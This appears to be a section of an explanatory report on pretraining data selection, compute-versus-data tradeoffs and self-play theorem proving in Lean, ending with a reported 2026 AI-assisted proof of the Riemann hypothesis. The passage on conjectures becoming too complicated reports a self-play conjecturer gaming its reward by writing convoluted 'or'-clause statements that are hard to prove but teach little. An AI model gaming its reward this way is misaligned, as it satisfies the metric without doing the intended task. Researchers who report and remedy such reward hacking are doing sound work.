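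DoReMi also offers some evidence that small experiments can carry over to large models. Data shares found with a 280-million-parameter proxy model worked for a model almost 30 times as large. But a 1-billion-parameter proxy produced quite different shares and a smaller speedup, of almost 2x. Xie and colleagues suspected that their training procedure works less well for larger proxies. The large run depended on Google DeepMind, where Xie was an intern.

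### What later researchers use

DSIR soon became a baseline for newer methods. *DsDm* (2024), which estimates how each training text affects a model's performance on chosen tasks, compared its method with DSIR and described DSIR as matching word counts. By late 2025 the usual comparison was with large web collections filtered by quality classifiers. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports reading-comprehension results for seven versions of the FineWeb collection, none made with DSIR. FineWeb scored 46.0 without the newer filtering methods, 48.2 when filtered with the DCLM classifier, and 48.8 when filtered with the paper's own method, which considers quality and variety together.

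The DCLM filter keeps the pages that a simple classifier ranks highest, much like the stricter GPT-3 filter that DSIR narrowly beat in 2023. So the field has kept DSIR's aim but dropped its random sampling. Evidence for DoReMi's main result, at 8 billion parameters, still comes from the original experiments.

Some researchers now choose which text to generate as well as which to keep. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a generator to rewrite human text and rewards it for output that most helps the model being pretrained.

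### Saving compute and saving data

DSIR and DoReMi mainly save compute. In the BERT experiment, DSIR kept 51.2 million passages from a collection of 1.6 billion, or about 3%. Discarding the rest makes sense for a developer without enough compute to train on it, but doesn't help one who has already trained on everything.

A developer with 15 trillion tokens could train on all of them or only the best third. With compute for 5 trillion tokens, the best third is probably the right choice. With compute for 60 trillion, training would take four passes through the full collection or twelve through the best third, and twelve is well past the point where repetition stops being worthwhile. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) tested a small version of this choice on 100-million-parameter models. When the best 1% of the text amounted to only 26 million tokens, loosening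 the filter consistently worked better than repeating that 1%. With less compute, repeating high-quality text can work better than using a larger, loosely filtered pool, as it did in an earlier experiment cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026).

Research on data selection can raise estimates of the supply of training data by showing that neglected text is useful. Villalobos and colleagues explained why they now counted so much of the web as usable by citing a finding that models trained on The Pile improved when web text made up a larger share of the data.

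Kim and colleagues, a Stanford group that includes Liang but not Ma, studied the opposite problem. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and let compute grow without limit. With the usual methods, more passes over the data or more parameters eventually made the loss worse, because the model memorized its training text. The best loss they could reach with these methods was 3.75.

Raising weight decay to about 30 times its usual value reduced memorization, and the loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models also worked better than using any one of them, because each model seems to learn somewhat different patterns from the same text. Combining both changes lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The usual methods would need 5.17 times as much data to reach that loss.

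That figure is for infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best combination the group trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had the same effect as using 3.75 times the data. It also took over 20 times as much computation as a 600-million-parameter model trained in the usual way with four passes over the data. Some of the extra computation is temporary, since the group trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight others of its size and kept 83% of the improvement.

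*Pre-training under infinite compute* also tests its method on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B. Eight copies trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on 73 billion. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score of a 4-billion-token run from 30.6% to 34.5%.

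When training from scratch, the group tested at most 1.6 billion tokens of data, and 15 trillion is more than 9,000 times as much. Their fitted curves predict that the fivefold saving will persist at larger scales. If it does, and training sets would otherwise keep growing 2.4-fold a year, public text would last a little under two years longer.

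## Can a model keep improving on problems it writes itself?

Ma doubted that scaling would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, partly because of the limits of web text. He told No Priors that a model would have to be superhuman to prove it, and that he found it "very hard to believe" that training on Common Crawl alone could produce even a good mathematician. His group has since worked on a new method in which a model writes its own training problems.

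### Two limits of reinforcement learning

Ma introduced the method in his February 2025 post on X to get around the two limits he saw in reinforcement learning: gains grow only logarithmically with compute, and they are limited by the difficulty of the training problems.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) lists scores that show how much compute improvement takes under the first limit. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, solved 51.6% of the high-school problems in miniF2F with 128 attempts at each, and 60.2% with 102,400. So 800 times the compute raised the score by 8.6 points, a little under one point per doubling. At that rate, reaching 70% would take about 200 million attempts per problem. These figures are for compute used after training, but Ma makes the same claim about training itself in his post.

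Long proofs help explain the slow progress. If a model has an even chance of getting each step right, a 10-step proof takes about 1,000 attempts and a 20-step proof about a million. The model learns only from its successes, which become rarer as it works through the easier problems. Dong and Ma cite an earlier prover that used 98.5% of its compute on attempts that produced no proof.

The second limit is that a fixed set of problems eventually stops being useful for training, because a model learns little from problems it always solves and nothing from those it never solves. Dong and Ma thought a model was unlikely to learn college-level techniques by practising on high-school problems. They also doubted that there were enough open problems to train on.

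### How STP works

STP, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, supplies problems that are just within the model's reach. One language model has two roles: as conjecturer it writes mathematical statements, and as prover it tries to prove them. It writes both in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to mark the answers. Dong and Ma first trained the model in both roles on human-written proofs. Each round of self-play then had five steps:

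1. The conjecturer received a theorem the prover had already proved, along with the proof and usually a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof relied on. It wrote a new, related statement.
2. The prover made 32 attempts at each new statement, and at each statement in an existing collection that it had not yet proved.
3. Lean checked the attempts.
4. The conjecturer trained on statements that the prover had proved in one to eight of its 32 attempts, provided the proof used the lemma.
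5. The prover trained on its correct proofs, leaving out statements it could prove at least half the time.

In one case the conjecturer started from 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², which holds when x is between 0 and 1. It wrote the more general statement that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The new statement is harder, but it can also be proved by expanding the power.

The fourth step makes the problems harder over time. As the prover improves, it goes from proving a certain kind of statement in three of 32 attempts to proving it in 20, and the conjecturer is no longer rewarded for writing more of them. As a safeguard, Dong and Ma dropped the 20% of statements with the shortest proofs relative to their own length, since these tended to be artificially complicated. They also gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved statements in the collection, because in early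 runs the conjecturer had drifted towards algebra whatever topic it started from.

### What STP achieved

Over 48 rounds, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens. By the end it had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements. The previous best, 13.2%, came from expert iteration, which alternates between attempting a fixed set of problems and training on the correct proofs. That result used a different model, but STP also did better than expert iteration when both started from the same model.

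Nobody could score 100% on LeanWorkbook, because many of its statements are false or lack a necessary assumption. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and judged only seven provable, which puts the highest possible score between 39% and 69%.

A second experiment, in the proof language Isabelle, suggests why self-play helped. When the model had proved about 11% of the collection, only 131 of its 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements were correct. It proved at least 47% of its own conjectures, which therefore gave it much more to learn from.

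STP scored 65.0% on miniF2F with 3,200 attempts per problem. With only 128 attempts it scored 61.2%, more than DeepSeek's model had scored with 102,400. Some of that lead came from practising on the benchmarks' validation problems. A version that ran self-play on LeanWorkbook alone, for half as many rounds, needed 3,200 attempts to reach 61.1%. STP also solved eight of the 644 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench, compared with six for the best earlier system. These were leading results in early 2025, but AI systems now do far better.

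STP didn't remove the first of Ma's two limits. As the number of attempts rose from 128 to 25,600, its miniF2F score went from 61.2% to 67.6%, and that of DeepSeek's model went from 51.6% to 58.4%. Both gained a little under one percentage point per doubling of attempts. Self-play gave the model a higher starting score but didn't increase the gain from each doubling.

### Conjectures that become too complicated

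Ma wrote in his post that STP "conjectures & proves indefinitely". In April 2026 his group reported in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) that existing self-play methods stop improving when run for long enough, and attributed this to the conjecturer. Dong is a co-author of the paper and Ma is the last author.

The conjecturer earns a reward for statements that are difficult but possible to prove, and it can produce these by making them convoluted. In one long run, over 80% of its statements ended up with conclusions made of "or" clauses, compared with under 10% of the real problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. "A or B or C or D" is true if any one part is true, so it can be hard to prove simply because the prover has to find the right part. Practising on such statements teaches the prover little about other problems.

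The group's remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), makes two changes. The conjecturer now starts from an unsolved problem and has to write a simpler statement that would help to solve it. A third copy of the model, the Guide, then scores the statement:

score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement includes an assumption it doesn't need, and otherwise 0. The whole score is zero if complexity is 3 or 4. The conjecturer's reward is the score multiplied by the share of the prover's attempts that failed, but the reward is zero if every attempt failed or if the statement was among the easiest 30%.

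Suppose the prover succeeds in two of eight attempts at a statement with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. Its score is 6 and the reward, before rescaling, is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. An equally difficult statement with a complexity of 3 gets no reward.

Bailey and colleagues helped shape this preference by reading the conjectures from a long test run, noting their flaws and changing the Guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini to give its scores in the right format.

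### A small model against a large one

For the main experiment, the group used 3,323 Lean problems and the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. After 6.3 million attempts, this small model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts per problem.

The large model made four attempts at each of the 3,323 problems, or about 13,300 in total. The small model made over 470 times as many, counting attempts at its own conjectures. Even if each of the large model's attempts took 96 times as much compute, in proportion to its size, the small model used about five times as much overall. The small model also trained on the problems in the test, and a problem counted as solved if the model had proved it at any point during training. Bailey and colleagues present the large model only as a reference point.

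Comparing SGS with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is more informative. The group fitted curves to both runs and estimated that SGS would level off at a solve rate 7% higher than reinforcement learning's. SGS solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning never solved, although the SGS run was twice as long.

Most of the improvement seems to come from starting with unsolved problems. When the group removed both that step and the Guide, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning. Removing only the Guide lowered the estimated final solve rate from 67.1% to 65.5%, and the group advises caution about differences of less than 1.1%. Keeping the conjecturer fixed helped less than training it, because its problems soon became too easy for the prover.

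The estimated limit of 67.1% is well short of indefinite improvement. Some of the remaining problems may be impossible to prove, though the group tried to filter those out. The formula they fitted always levels off, so it could not have shown endless improvement even if there had been some. The group expects the Guide would have to keep learning for self-play to solve the hardest problems.

### More theorems or more useful ones?

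*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, June 2026) helps explain how a prover can keep learning new theorems without getting closer to the ones people care about. It treats mathematics as a network in which each theorem is a point, and a link joins two theorems if any prover would have nearly the same chance of proving either. The conjecturer moves at random from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems the conjecturer finds.

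Chen and Li proved that if the network is well connected, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. "Well connected" means that for any finite group of theorems, at least a fixed share of their links lead outside the group. At 10% growth a round, for example, the prover could prove over 100 times as many theorems after 50 rounds.

But they could all be much the same, such as ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the prover knows, and propose a conjecturer that chooses statements to make that number large. Their distinction fits the SGS experiment, in which removing the Guide led the conjecturer to produce far more provable problems but the prover to solve fewer target problems. Chen and Li did not test their conjecturer on a language model, and nobody has shown that real mathematics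 is as well connected as the proof requires.

### Pretraining without any human data

Self-play might also relieve the shortage of human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues started with two untrained models. One, the generator, wrote short computer programs, and the other, the learner, tried to predict their output one byte at a time. Ma was not involved, but the group first used a difficulty-based reward like those in his two papers. They dropped it because adding random bytes can make a program arbitrarily difficult without teaching the learner anything.

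They instead rewarded the generator for programs that would move the learner's parameters in the same direction as its recent learning. As they used more compute, the learner became predictably better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. It improved much more slowly when it trained on programs drawn from a fixed distribution. However, the group used real web text and DNA to choose the training settings.

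A model trained this way can learn general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but it cannot learn what the capital of France is. At best, this training would reduce the amount of human text a developer needs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, 29 months after the *No Priors* interview, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said he had found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. He published no readable version because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked it. On 21 November, the Lean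 and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof took more than a single request to Claude. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and it produced a related result instead. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

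The published accounts of the proof do not explain how Anthropic trained the model. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge also did not disclose how much computing the search took. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), relays an Anthropic figure of at most 10²⁶ operations for training most of its 2026 models, including reinforcement learning. The figure may not cover the model that Alpöge used. The mention of reinforcement learning indicates that Anthropic trains Claude on more than web text, but it does not show whether Claude practised on problems it had written itself.

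The proof therefore doesn't count against Ma's doubt, which was about scaling up training on web text alone. Testing that doubt would require a model trained only on web text, and no published experiment comes close. The proof fits his call for new methods better, but only loosely, since an expert's guidance and a great deal of compute may have mattered as much as any change in training. His caution also wasn't unusual for 2024. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the announcement forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035.

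Yudkowsky also argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That is hard to judge while the methods are unpublished, but self-play as Ma's group practises it does depend on a reliable test. Lean can check millions of lines that no person has read, and most subjects have no comparable checker. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a conjecturer could write unit tests along with its coding problems, and that trained models could check proofs written in ordinary language, though all their experiments were in Lean.
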